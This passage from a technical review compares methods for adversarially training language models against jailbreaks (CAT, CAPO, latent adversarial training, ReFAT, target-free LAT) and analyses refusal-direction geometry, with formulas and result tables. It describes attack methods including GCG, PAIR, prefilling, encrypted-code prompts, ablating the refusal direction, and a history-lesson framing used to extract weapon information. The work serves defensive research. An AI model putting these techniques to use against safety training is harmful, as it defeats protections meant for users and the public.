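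Which prompts were used mattered more than how many. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective, and compared them at equal rates of compliance with harmless requests. The model trained on the most effective prompts resisted 78% of inpainting attacks, while the one trained on the least effective resisted 39%. Training on a single effective prompt per behaviour gave 46%. Testing prompts against the model before training can therefore improve a supervised dataset considerably, even if nobody updates the prompts afterwards.

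Training with GCG left R2D2 vulnerable to PAIR, but MixAT's results show that this need not happen. PAIR succeeded in only 3% of cases against Llama-3-8B and 2% against Qwen2.5-14B when these models were trained with MixAT. However, the Qwen model answered only 38.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, down from 74.8% before training. Hu and colleagues did not include a supervised model tuned to the same level of caution, so it is unclear how much of MixAT's resistance to PAIR comes from refusing more prompts of all kinds.

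## Experiments with perturbed embeddings and hidden layers

Researchers began attacking vectors instead of words mainly to save compute. An attacker who changes vectors can follow the gradient directly, while GCG must try hundreds of token replacements and run the model on each. Attacks that rewrite whole prompts also take a lot of compute, as Fu and Wang note. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, timed training with text attacks and with embedding attacks on Mistral-7B. One weight update took 1,568 seconds with R2D2's text attacks and 3.2 seconds with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. R2D2 used batches four times as large, so it took about 120 times as long per training example.

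Vector attacks take little enough compute that researchers can train more models, and the main experiments with these attacks all include some version trained without an attacker.

### Embedding-space training

Xhonneux and colleagues call their method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Each training example consists of a harmful prompt $x$, a refusal $y$ (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer $\hat y$. Every step begins with a search for the change to the embeddings that makes the harmful answer most likely:

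$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\;\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

Here $E(x)$ is the sequence of token embeddings and $\delta_i$ the vector added to the $i$-th of them. The budget $\epsilon$ is set for each model, between 0.05 and 0.3 times the average length of its embeddings. The model then trains on the altered prompt, together with an ordinary request $x_u$ and its answer $y_u$:

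$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAT}}=-\tfrac12\log p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)+\tfrac12\log p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)$$

The middle term can fall without limit as the harmful answer becomes less likely. In early runs, it dominated training until the models stopped answering ordinary requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore nearly switch off each of the two safety terms once that term falls below a cutoff.

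They also tried a version based on preference optimisation, continuous adversarial preference optimisation (CAPO), which compares the trained model under attack with the original model $p_0$ on the unaltered prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad m=\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid E(x)+\delta^*)}{p_0(\hat y\mid x)}$$

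With $\beta=0.25$, training pushes $m$ toward 2. Suppose the original model gives the refusal a log-probability of −1 and the harmful answer −3, and the attack brings both to −2 in the model being trained. Then $m$ is (−2 + 1) − (−2 + 3) = −2, and the loss is 16. If training raises the refusal to −1 and lowers the harmful answer to −5 under attack, $m$ is 2 and the loss is zero. Raising $m$ above 2 increases the loss again, which keeps the model near the original, so CAPO needs no ordinary data.

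To measure how much the attack during training contributes, Xhonneux and colleagues ran the CAPO loss on the same examples with the attack switched off. On Gemma-2B, GCG succeeded 70% of the time before training, 67.5% after training without the attack and 17.5% after training with it. On Phi-3-Mini, the rates were 25%, 27.5% and 0%. Each rate comes from only 40 requests, but the gap between training with and without the attack is 20 requests on Gemma. The control is preference training and also uses harmful answers, so it differs from the plain supervised refusal training that most developers would compare with. The paper reports only GCG results for this control. On Gemma, a single gradient step per attack worked as well as ten, with a GCG success rate of 7.5%.

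The next table compares the models before and after training with attacks. The harmless requests are 40 commands such as "Tell me a story", phrased like the harmful ones in HarmBench.

| Model (original / CAT / CAPO) | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70 / 5 / 17.5 | 27.5 / 15 / 12.5 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 5.8 / 4.6 / 4.6 |
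| Phi-3-Mini | 25 / 5 / 0 | 40 / 40 / 0 | 97.5 / 65 / 90 | 8.1 / 7.4 / 7.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5 / 17.5 / – | 90 / 77.5 / – | 100 / 100 / – | 6.7 / 5.8 / – |
| Zephyr-7B | 75 / 5 / – | 87.5 / 10 / – | 100 / 99 / – | 7.3 / 5.5 / – |

GCG's success rate fell sharply on every model. PAIR's fell on Zephyr but barely changed on Mistral, and on Phi-3 the change depended on the loss.

All four models also became worse at conversation. MMLU scores hardly reflect this, dropping by at most 3.6 points, because evaluators usually run the test without the chat markers that surround a user's message. A model can therefore refuse most requests in a chat and still score well. When Xhonneux and colleagues added the markers, Zephyr after CAT refused 217 of 5,700 MMLU questions, while the original refused none. The cause may be that nearly all the training prompts were commands. The trained models tended to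 refuse commands and accept polite questions, whether or not the content was harmful. Gemma after CAPO complied with 10% of politely worded harmful requests, compared with 5% for the original, although CAT still lowered Mistral's rate from 42.5% to 15%.

### Targeted attacks on hidden layers

Hidden layers represent a prompt more abstractly than embeddings do, so an attacker there may be able to imitate a change of meaning with a small vector. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, hoped that training against such attacks would remove the circuits behind harmful answers, which they think ordinary fine-tuning leaves in place. Earlier LAT methods used an untargeted attacker, which only made the desired answer less likely. Theirs pushes towards one specified harmful answer:

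$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\hat y\big),\qquad \min_\theta\;\sum_{(x,y,\hat y)}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y\big)$$

where $f_\theta$ stands for the layers below the attack and $g_\theta$ for the layers above it. For jailbreaks, they attack the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, and each layer has its own limit $\epsilon$, which they chose by trying several values. The attacker may alter only the prompt's tokens, because the attacker and the model work towards different answers. Untargeted attacks gave similar protection against some jailbreaks and much worse protection against others.

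Their full method for jailbreaks adds these latent attacks to embedding-space training. The control model trained on the same prompts, refusals and harmful answers without an attacker. It learned to make the refusals more likely and the harmful answers less likely, as in R2D2. The table gives success rates for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. AutoPrompt is an older search that swaps tokens, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant.

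| Attack | Original (%) | Trained without an attacker (%) | Trained with embedding and latent attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |

The control, which trained the model without an attacker, achieved about 84% of the full method's reduction in success rate for both GCG and prefilling. The prefilling result supports the earlier argument that a loss on the tokens of a harmful answer teaches the model to stop continuing one, even without attacks during training. However, the control made the model more vulnerable to PAIR's rewritten requests, while the full method made it less vulnerable.

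This protection barely increased over-refusal, at least on harmless requests that GPT-4 wrote in the style of the harmful ones. The model answered 99.8% of them, compared with 100% for the control. Its MMLU score was 61.3%, compared with 63.9% for the control. The training took nine times as many forward and backward passes as the control's, and the control didn't get the extra compute in another form, such as more prompts. On Llama-2, the full method took over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer GPU hours. Counting passes, as most of these papers do, can therefore overstate how much GPU time a method saves.

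The absolute attack success rates are probably too high. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimate that, in some cases, most of the attacks the automatic grader marked as successful had failed. They could also still break the model manually, for instance by asking about an incendiary weapon as part of a history lesson. They trained no Llama-3 model with embedding attacks alone, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of adding hidden-layer attacks. They did train such a model for Llama-2, and there the combination of both attacks gave more robustness on average than embedding attacks alone.

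### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

Yu and colleagues designed ReFAT, refusal feature adversarial training, on the hypothesis that very different jailbreaks all work by weakening the refusal direction. They ran GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks on 400 HarmBench requests, against Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. For each attack $A$, they took the set $D_A$ of requests on which it succeeded and averaged the change in the residual stream at the end of the user's message:

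$$\mathbf{s}_A=\frac{1}{|D_A|}\sum_{x\in D_A}\big(\mathbf{h}(A(x))-\mathbf{h}(x)\big)$$

They then computed the cosine between $\mathbf{s}_A$ and $-\mathbf{r}$, the reverse of the refusal direction. For all four attacks, this cosine was well above the cosine with a direction computed from randomly grouped prompts. The similarity appeared in every layer except the earliest. On average, a successful attack moved the representation of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one.

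Yu and colleagues kept only the attacks that worked, so some similarity was to be expected. A successfully attacked model should look more like one about to comply, whichever attack was used. The researchers therefore also tested whether the component along $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ caused the compliance. They gave the models the successful attack prompts again, but fixed this component at its average for the original requests. Nearly all the attacks then failed.

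Restoring the component probably did not stop the attacks by making the models refuse everything, as adding the direction did for Arditi and colleagues, because the models' MT-Bench scores barely changed under the same edit (from 7.24 to 7.07 for Llama). Yu and colleagues report no such test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where a side effect would be most likely. Their result also seems to conflict with a later finding by Chua and colleagues that PAIR prompts left the refusal signal present and suppressed the separate harmfulness signal. The two results may be compatible, though. The harmfulness signal is strongest at the end of the instruction, close to where Yu and colleagues took their measurements, so their "refusal feature" may partly be a harmfulness feature.

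Their last piece of evidence is weaker. To show that the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation, they compared it with 99 random vectors of equal length. In the last few layers, it lowered the safety score more than nearly all of them, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any meaningful direction would do the same. The relevant comparison is with the perturbation that a gradient search finds.

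### Training with the refusal direction removed

ReFAT does away with the search. The program computes the refusal direction at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless training prompts, and recomputes it every four steps as the model changes. For a share $q$ of the steps, it ablates the direction while the model reads the harmful prompts, and the model must learn to refuse anyway:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ReFAT}}=-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{refuse}}}\big[\,q\,\log p_\theta(y\mid x,\text{ablated})+(1-q)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_{\text{ordinary}}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

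Yu and colleagues chose $q=0.5$ and ablated roughly the last three-quarters of the layers, from layer 8 to 32 in Llama and Mistral and from 7 to 28 in Gemma. The attack has no size limit $\epsilon$ because ablation is the only perturbation the attacker can make. They did not use ablation on ordinary requests, or on any requests after training.

Yu and colleagues used ReFAT with $q=0$ as their control, which is supervised refusal training on the same 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. The refusals and training procedure were also the same, so the two models differ only in the ablation during training. Few comparisons in this literature isolate the attacker's effect so well. The embedding-space models (CAT) were trained on the same prompts, but with their own default settings and an additional loss on harmful answers. For LAT, the table uses the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues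 released, which was trained on different data. The ablation column gives the share of requests that got a harmful answer when the tester ablated the refusal direction.

| Model and training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | AutoDAN (%) | Human-written (%) | Ablation (%) | Harmless XSTest prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
| Llama, supervised | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
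| Llama, embedding-space | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| Llama, LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| Llama, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Mistral, supervised | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| Mistral, embedding-space | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| Mistral, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
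| Gemma-7B, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Gemma, supervised | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
| Gemma, embedding-space | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 87.9 |
| Gemma, ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

The clearest evidence for ReFAT comes from Mistral. GCG succeeded against the supervised control 57.5% of the time and against the ReFAT model 16.6% of the time. Greater caution can't explain the difference, because both models answered 88.4% of the harmless XSTest prompts. ReFAT also halved PAIR's success rate relative to the control. It didn't reduce general ability by comparison, with MT-Bench scores slightly above the control's on all three models and MMLU scores within 0.2 points. Each ReFAT training step takes about 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for supervised training.

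The supervised control already stopped most of the human-written jailbreaks on Mistral and Gemma, and ReFAT gave no further improvement on Gemma. Training with an attacker therefore matters most against adaptive attacks. Llama had much more safety training to begin with, and training it on 5,000 further refusals changed almost nothing except its response to plain harmful requests. Its compliance with those fell from 10.4% to 4.9%, compared with 7.6% for ReFAT and 7.4% for embedding-space training.

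Two details of the set-up probably make ReFAT look better than it is. Its training data included 150 prompts from XSTest, though none of the 100 used for testing. The control was trained on the same prompts, but over-refusal still looks lower than it would on unfamiliar ones. The ablation test also repeats the edit ReFAT was trained to withstand, so a low attack success rate there is weaker evidence of general robustness than a low rate against PAIR. The GCG prompts that still broke the Llama model often shifted its answer into Italian or slang, and Yu and colleagues suggest computing the refusal direction from more varied prompts.

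### Attacks without a target

In the October 2026 preprint *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, Chen, Wang and colleagues argue that all these attackers elicit too narrow a range of behaviour. A targeted attacker pushes each prompt towards one written answer, and ablating the refusal direction mostly leads to direct compliance. Real jailbreaks also produce role play, code and answers in other languages, and a model trained without examples of such behaviour may not learn to refuse it.

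Their attacker has no harmful answer to aim for. It learns 64 vectors $\mathbf{v}_k$ of length 1 and adds each in turn, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to every token at layer 10. The program then measures how far the vector moves the residual stream at layer 20, averaged over eight harmful prompts. With $\mathbf{h}_{20}(x;\lambda\mathbf{v}_k)$ for the layer-20 activations under the perturbation, the attacker solves

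$$\max_{\mathbf{v}_1,\dots,\mathbf{v}_{64}}\;\lVert[\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_{64}]\rVert_*,\qquad \mathbf{c}_k=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{h}_{20}(x;\lambda\mathbf{v}_k)-\mathbf{h}_{20}(x)\big]$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, and it is higher when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 3 give a nuclear norm of 4.2 if they point in the same direction and 6 if they are at right angles. After ten steps of this search, the model trains for 20 steps under all the perturbations to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's. The strength $\lambda$ was 15 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B.

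This objective rewards any large change in behaviour, harmful or not, and for a model that refuses, compliance is apparently one of the largest changes available. In one run, the share of perturbed answers that were harmful rose from 17% with random vectors to 67% after nine steps. Chen and colleagues also grouped the harmful answers to each prompt by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which rose from 0.07 to 0.70. With natural logarithms, 0.70 is about the entropy of two equally common kinds of answer. The attacks therefore became more varied, but the range for any one prompt was still modest, unless the grouping was too coarse to detect finer differences.

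Chen and colleagues report the average StrongREJECT score instead of an attack success rate. This score also accounts for how useful a harmful answer is. The table gives the mean over their seven attacks. The CodeChameleon attack hides the request in an encrypted programming task, and OR-Bench consists of harmless prompts that border on harmful. DAT is Hu and colleagues' method, which uses generated prompts and embedding attacks.

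| Training (Qwen / Llama / Mistral) | Mean harm score, seven attacks | Harm score, CodeChameleon | Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 29.4 / 15.7 / 50.8 | 23.3 / 22.3 / 25.9 | 5.6 / 10.0 / 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 / 6.6 / 12.7 | 19.9 / 19.2 / 22.8 | 21.5 / 38.4 / 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 / 7.2 / 12.1 | 18.9 / 18.7 / 22.3 | 16.7 / 29.9 / 3.6 |
| DAT | 8.7 / 6.3 / 10.9 | 19.4 / 19.0 / 21.4 | 15.4 / 27.4 / 3.3 |
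| Target-free LAT | 4.1 / 4.2 / 5.3 | 6.3 / 8.3 / 8.9 | 12.5 / 19.5 / 4.2 |

The older methods barely reduced CodeChameleon's score, but target-free training cut it by well over half. This is good evidence for the argument about narrowness, since some of the learned vectors made the model answer in code. CodeChameleon accounts for nearly three-quarters of target-free training's lead over DAT on Llama. Against TAP's rewritten requests, target-free training led DAT by one to three points.

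Over-refusal rose under every method, though on Qwen and Llama it rose least under target-free training. In the linear example in the theory section, an attacker who alters only harmful prompts pushes the boundary towards harmless ones. Target-free training may reduce this effect because it also perturbs the harmless prompts and penalises any change in the answers. Chen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, separate from those in the test, and it is unclear whether the other methods were given similar data.

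The main comparison has no supervised control, but a smaller experiment on Qwen includes one and holds all other factors constant. Supervised fine-tuning without an attacker reached the lowest training loss but produced the least robust model. Training with a single targeted vector improved robustness, and training with 64 dissimilar vectors matched training with all 512. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of the attacks drives robustness, but going from one vector to 64 increases the number of attacks as well as their variety. Separating the two effects would require training a model with 64 similar vectors.

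The search takes 0.012 seconds per perturbation, compared with 0.85 for targeted LAT and 0.24 for ReFAT. It always produces 64 perturbations at once, so a full search takes about as long as finding one perturbation with targeted LAT and needs roughly 64 times the memory for activations.

### From vectors to real prompts

Protection against perturbed vectors carries over well to attacks that add optimised strings. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, each vector method at least halved GCG's success rate relative to the supervised control on every base model they tested it on. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between their models' resistance to embedding attacks and their resistance to GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that they calculated the correlation from four models, all versions of Gemma-2B, so it is weak evidence about other models or attacks.

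Rewritten requests are harder to defend against. On Mistral, PAIR succeeded about as often after embedding-space training (45.7%) as after supervised training (43.4%), which fits the small improvement that Xhonneux and colleagues found on the same model. A rewritten request shares few tokens with the original, so it lies far outside any small region around the original's embeddings. If this distance were the whole explanation, training against attacks on hidden layers should help more, because two wordings of one request become more alike in deeper layers. ReFAT's results fit this, but on Llama the LAT model resisted PAIR less well than the embedding-space model did.

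The protection from vector training is also limited by the size of the perturbations used in training. When Xhonneux and colleagues allowed embedding changes of any size, the attack broke all of their trained models. As with circuit breakers, this weakness matters only when the attacker runs the model himself. The main tests in these four papers also leave out multi-turn attacks, which self-play training hardly reduced.

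### Where the rankings disagree

No method is best across all models and attacks. On Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues found ReFAT much better than LAT against PAIR (11.5% compared with 20.7%) but worse against GCG. Chen and colleagues retrained both methods on the same base model and found targeted LAT slightly better against GCG and also against TAP, which is closely related to PAIR. On Qwen, they found ReFAT better against all seven attacks. Most of these gaps are small, and the data, graders and attacks differ, so these results don't support a general ranking of the two.

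The results on over-refusal conflict more sharply. The LAT model answered 99.8% of harmless requests in its developers' own test and 98.0% of those from XSTest in Yu and colleagues' test, the highest share in their table. Chen and colleagues' LAT model refused 38.4% of OR-Bench, the worst result in their table. OR-Bench is harder and the training data were different, but differences in grading probably also contribute to the gap. Yu and colleagues report that the original Llama-3-8B answers 97.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, while Hu and colleagues report 66.0% for what appears to be the same model.

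The most important disagreement for the comparison with supervised training is about the control. On Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues' control left GCG's success rate about the same (27.1% before and 28.3% after), while Sheshadri and colleagues' control reduced it from 19.7% to 3.9%. The most plausible reason is that only Sheshadri and colleagues' control also trained the model to make harmful answers less likely, although the prompts differed too. Embedding-space training lowers GCG's success rate by more than 16 points compared with the weaker control, while embedding and latent attacks together lower it by three points compared with the stronger one. Part of the benefit that papers attribute to the attacker may therefore come from the loss on harmful answers, which a developer can easily add to supervised training. This can't explain ReFAT's gains over its control, because neither the ReFAT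 model nor the control was trained on harmful answers.

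## Measurements of refusal inside the trained models

The five-feature example in the theory section suggested that adversarial training might spread refusal over more of the network, making it harder to remove with a single edit. Attack success rates can't test this idea, because a model could resist attacks whether many features support its refusals, one feature supports them strongly, or it refuses almost everything. Researchers therefore compare the activations of models trained in different ways. They measure how many directions separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, how far those directions turn during training, and how the model behaves after they are removed.

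### Counting and comparing directions

Most of these measurements start from a matrix of differences. For each pair of a harmful and a harmless prompt, the program subtracts the harmless prompt's residual-stream vector from the harmful one's and stores the result as a row. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the direction along which the rows, taken together, extend furthest. Next it finds the direction at right angles to the first along which they extend furthest, and so on. Papers call these directions components. The singular value $\sigma_i$ measures the extent along component $i$, which gives

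$$q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i\log q_i\Big)$$

where $q_i$ is the share of the differences that component $i$ explains. The effective rank is 1 if all the rows lie on one line and $k$ if they spread equally over $k$ directions.

Suppose two pairs of prompts give the differences (4, 1) and (4, −1). The first component lies along the first axis and explains 32/34, or 94%, of the total squared length. The effective rank is 1.25. If the differences are instead (4, 3) and (4, −3), the first component explains only 64% and the effective rank is 1.92. The average difference is (4, 0) in both cases, so the refusal direction is the same. Ablating it leaves (0, ±1) in the first case and (0, ±3) in the second, so later layers receive a larger remaining difference in the second case.

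Principal angles compare two sets of components, such as those from the same model at two points in training. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one set's span and any direction in the other's. The next is the smallest angle among the directions at right angles to the pair already found. A floor and a ramp that rises from it at 30 degrees share the line where they meet, so their principal angles are 0 and 30 degrees. An angle of 90 degrees means training has replaced a direction with an entirely new one.

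### Concentration after latent adversarial training

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7B. The baseline was the released chat model, and the other two added adapters trained on top of it, one with attacks on the embeddings and one with untargeted LAT attacks on the residual stream at layer 4. They applied SVD to the differences between each model's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions at layer 14. They also computed each model's refusal direction, ablated it at every layer, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model still refused. They repeated some of these tests with a direction taken from another model.

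| Model | Share of first component (%) | Share of first two (%) | Refusals after ablating its own direction (%) | After ablating the baseline's direction (%) | After ablating the LAT model's direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 49.4 | 54.2 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | 54 | 74 | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

Abbas and colleagues expected LAT to spread refusal over many directions, but they conclude that it made refusal more concentrated. An early summary of the same experiments called the result more distributed, and the measurements support both descriptions. After LAT, two components explain about three-quarters of the differences, compared with about half in the other models, so fewer directions matter overall. But the second component's share rose from 5% to 20%, so refusal now has two sizeable directions instead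 of one. Removing both should damage the LAT model more than the others, but this is a guess, because Abbas and colleagues ablated only one direction at a time.

Embedding-space training clearly did best when each model's own direction was ablated. The LAT model did slightly worse than the baseline, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (13.7% to 20.1% for LAT and 16.9% to 23.9% for the baseline), so the two may not differ. The order of the three models matches Labunets's finding that ablation removes fewer refusals when the stable rank is higher. The stable rank is one divided by the first component's share, which gives about 2.3 for embedding-space training, 2.0 for the baseline and 1.8 for LAT.

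In the columns with borrowed directions, ablating the LAT model's direction cut the embedding-space model's refusal rate to 13.7%, compared with 38.1% after ablating the embedding-space model's own direction. Its apparent resistance therefore came mostly from a poor choice of direction. The LAT direction was also the most damaging one tested on the baseline. Under the most damaging ablation tested on each model, the LAT model refused the most harmful requests (16.9%), followed by the embedding-space model (13.7%) and the baseline (10.8%). None of the three is durable against this attack, which is realistic because anyone with the weights could train a LAT adapter and use its direction.

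Abbas and colleagues suggest that LAT's perturbations give the model a more comprehensive representation of refusal, which would explain why its direction works so well elsewhere. The choice of prompts may also matter. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, so the two groups also differ in subject and style. If LAT made the differences in subject and style smaller at layer 14, the average would come closer to whatever controls refusal.

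The experiment can't show that the attacks caused any of these changes, because the other two models had further training on top of the baseline's supervised safety training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. A third adapter, trained on the same data without perturbations, would have separated the effect of the attacks from that of the extra training. The effect of embedding-space training also depended on the base model. Compared with supervised training, it made ablation less effective on Yu and colleagues' Llama-3-8B but more effective on their Gemma-7B.

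### R2D2 during training

Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed models through training instead of comparing only finished ones. They trained two LoRA adapters on the base version of Mistral-7B for 500 steps each. They trained one with R2D2, which continually updates a pool of GCG prompts, using the pool size and search settings of Mazeika and colleagues. They trained the other with supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a collection of general conversations.

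The supervised run included no set of harmful prompts paired with refusals. The R2D2 run used the same conversations and added harmful prompts, the attacker, a fixed refusal and a loss on harmful answers. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of these additions on a model otherwise trained only to follow instructions. It can't show whether R2D2 did better than supervised refusal training.

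The next table gives results for both runs. Lan and colleagues used one fixed set of GCG prompts throughout and generated new attacks only for R2D2, at just three steps. Three people graded the answers to 60 ordinary requests without knowing which model had written them.

| Step | Success of fixed GCG attacks (%): R2D2 / supervised | Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%): R2D2 / supervised | Ordinary requests with an at least partly helpful answer (%): R2D2 / supervised | Success of new GCG attacks on R2D2 (%) |
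|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 / 50.5 | 100 / 6.4 | 0 / 93.3 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 / 57.0 | 100 / 8.0 | – | – |
| 250 | 3.5 / 58.8 | 66.4 / 7.6 | 63.3 / 98.3 | 41.5 |
| 500 | 25.0 / 57.8 | 22.8 / 7.6 | 86.7 / 100 | 61.3 |

At step 50, R2D2 had reached the trivial solution that the theory predicts. No attack worked, new or old, but the model also refused every harmless XSTest prompt and gave no useful answer to any ordinary request. As training continued on ordinary conversations, the model started answering again and the attacks started working. By step 500 it was still less helpful than the supervised model on the lenient measure, though a similar share of its answers were fully helpful (25% compared with 22%).

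The fixed attacks greatly understate how much protection R2D2 had lost by step 500. They succeeded 25.0% of the time, while newly generated GCG attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and newly generated AutoDAN attacks only 27.0%. The supervised model was tested only with replayed prompts, which succeeded 57.8% of the time, so the size of R2D2's remaining advantage over it is unknown. An attack generated for the supervised model would probably have succeeded more often.

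The 61.3% also conflicts with the original R2D2 results, in which GCG never succeeded on the 200 standard HarmBench requests. Lan and colleagues attacked all 400 of HarmBench's text requests, including some that R2D2 had always handled badly. But 61.3% of 400 is 245, so even if every attack on the other 200 requests succeeded, at least 45 successes were on standard requests. The training setup probably explains more of the conflict, since Lan and colleagues trained only a LoRA adapter, in a single run.

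### The move from layer 24 to layer 0

At each of these steps, Lan and colleagues looked for the best refusal direction among candidates from five token positions and all but the last fifth of the layers. They tested each candidate in two ways. They added it to safe prompts and measured, with a cosine, how closely the activations came to resemble those of harmful prompts ($S_{\text{refuse}}$). They also removed it from harmful prompts and measured the resemblance to safe ones ($S_{\text{comply}}$). The selected direction maximises

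$$S=S_{\text{refuse}}+S_{\text{comply}}-D_{\text{KL}},\qquad D_{\text{KL}}\le 0.10$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on safe prompts before and after the removal. The limit of 0.10 excludes any direction whose removal disturbs the answers to safe prompts too much.

In the R2D2 run, the selected direction was in layer 23 or 24 up to step 100 and in layer 0 at steps 250 and 500. Its score fell from about 1.9 to 1.1, almost entirely because $S_{\text{refuse}}$ dropped from 0.97 to 0.20. Removing the direction still made harmful prompts look safe, but adding it no longer made safe prompts look harmful. In the supervised run, the selected direction was already in an early layer by step 50.

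Lan and colleagues interpret this as a reorganisation of refusal inside the model. They add that late layers may still separate harmful from safe prompts, and that only the best direction under their rule has moved. The rule itself may explain the move. A model that gives every prompt the same refusal makes very confident predictions, and removing one direction hardly changes them, so directions from late layers easily meet the rule's limit on such changes. Once the model answers safe prompts in different ways, removing a late direction disturbs those answers enough for the limit to exclude it. The timing in both runs is consistent with this explanation. R2D2's selected direction moved between steps 100 and 250, when its refusals of safe prompts first dropped below 100%. In the supervised run, it moved between steps 5 and 50, while refusals of safe prompts fell from 28.4% to 6.4%.

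A direction from layer 0 also reveals little about where the model decides to refuse, because the token positions come after the instruction and at most one attention layer has brought them information about the request by that point. The move is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training changes where refusal happens, particularly because it also occurred, and did so earlier, in the run without attacks.

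### A flat rank and a larger drift

The effective rank stayed between 1.23 and 1.27 in both runs, and one component always explained at least 95% of the total. The effective rank should have risen if adversarial training had spread refusal over more directions, so Lan and colleagues conclude that R2D2 did not give the model additional, independent ways to refuse.

Their matrix could hardly have shown such a change, though, because each row is an average over all the prompts at one layer and one position, which removes the variation between prompts. Abbas and colleagues instead used one row for each pair of prompts. In the earlier example, the differences (4, 3) and (4, −3) have an effective rank of 1.92, but their average, (4, 0), has an effective rank of 1. Residual-stream vectors also usually grow longer from layer to layer, so the rows from the last layers included dominate the result.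 The flat rank shows that the average difference kept pointing in much the same direction across those layers, but not how many directions separate individual harmful prompts from safe ones.

In these two runs, greater rotation of the refusal directions did not mean a more robust model. By step 500, the largest of the top three principal angles was 42.6 degrees under R2D2 and 53.3 degrees under supervised training, yet the fixed attacks succeeded much more often against the supervised model. The comparison is flawed because the angles measure change since a reference point, which was step 30 for R2D2 but step 5 for the supervised run. If the directions turn fastest at the beginning, the earlier reference point could explain the supervised run's larger angle.

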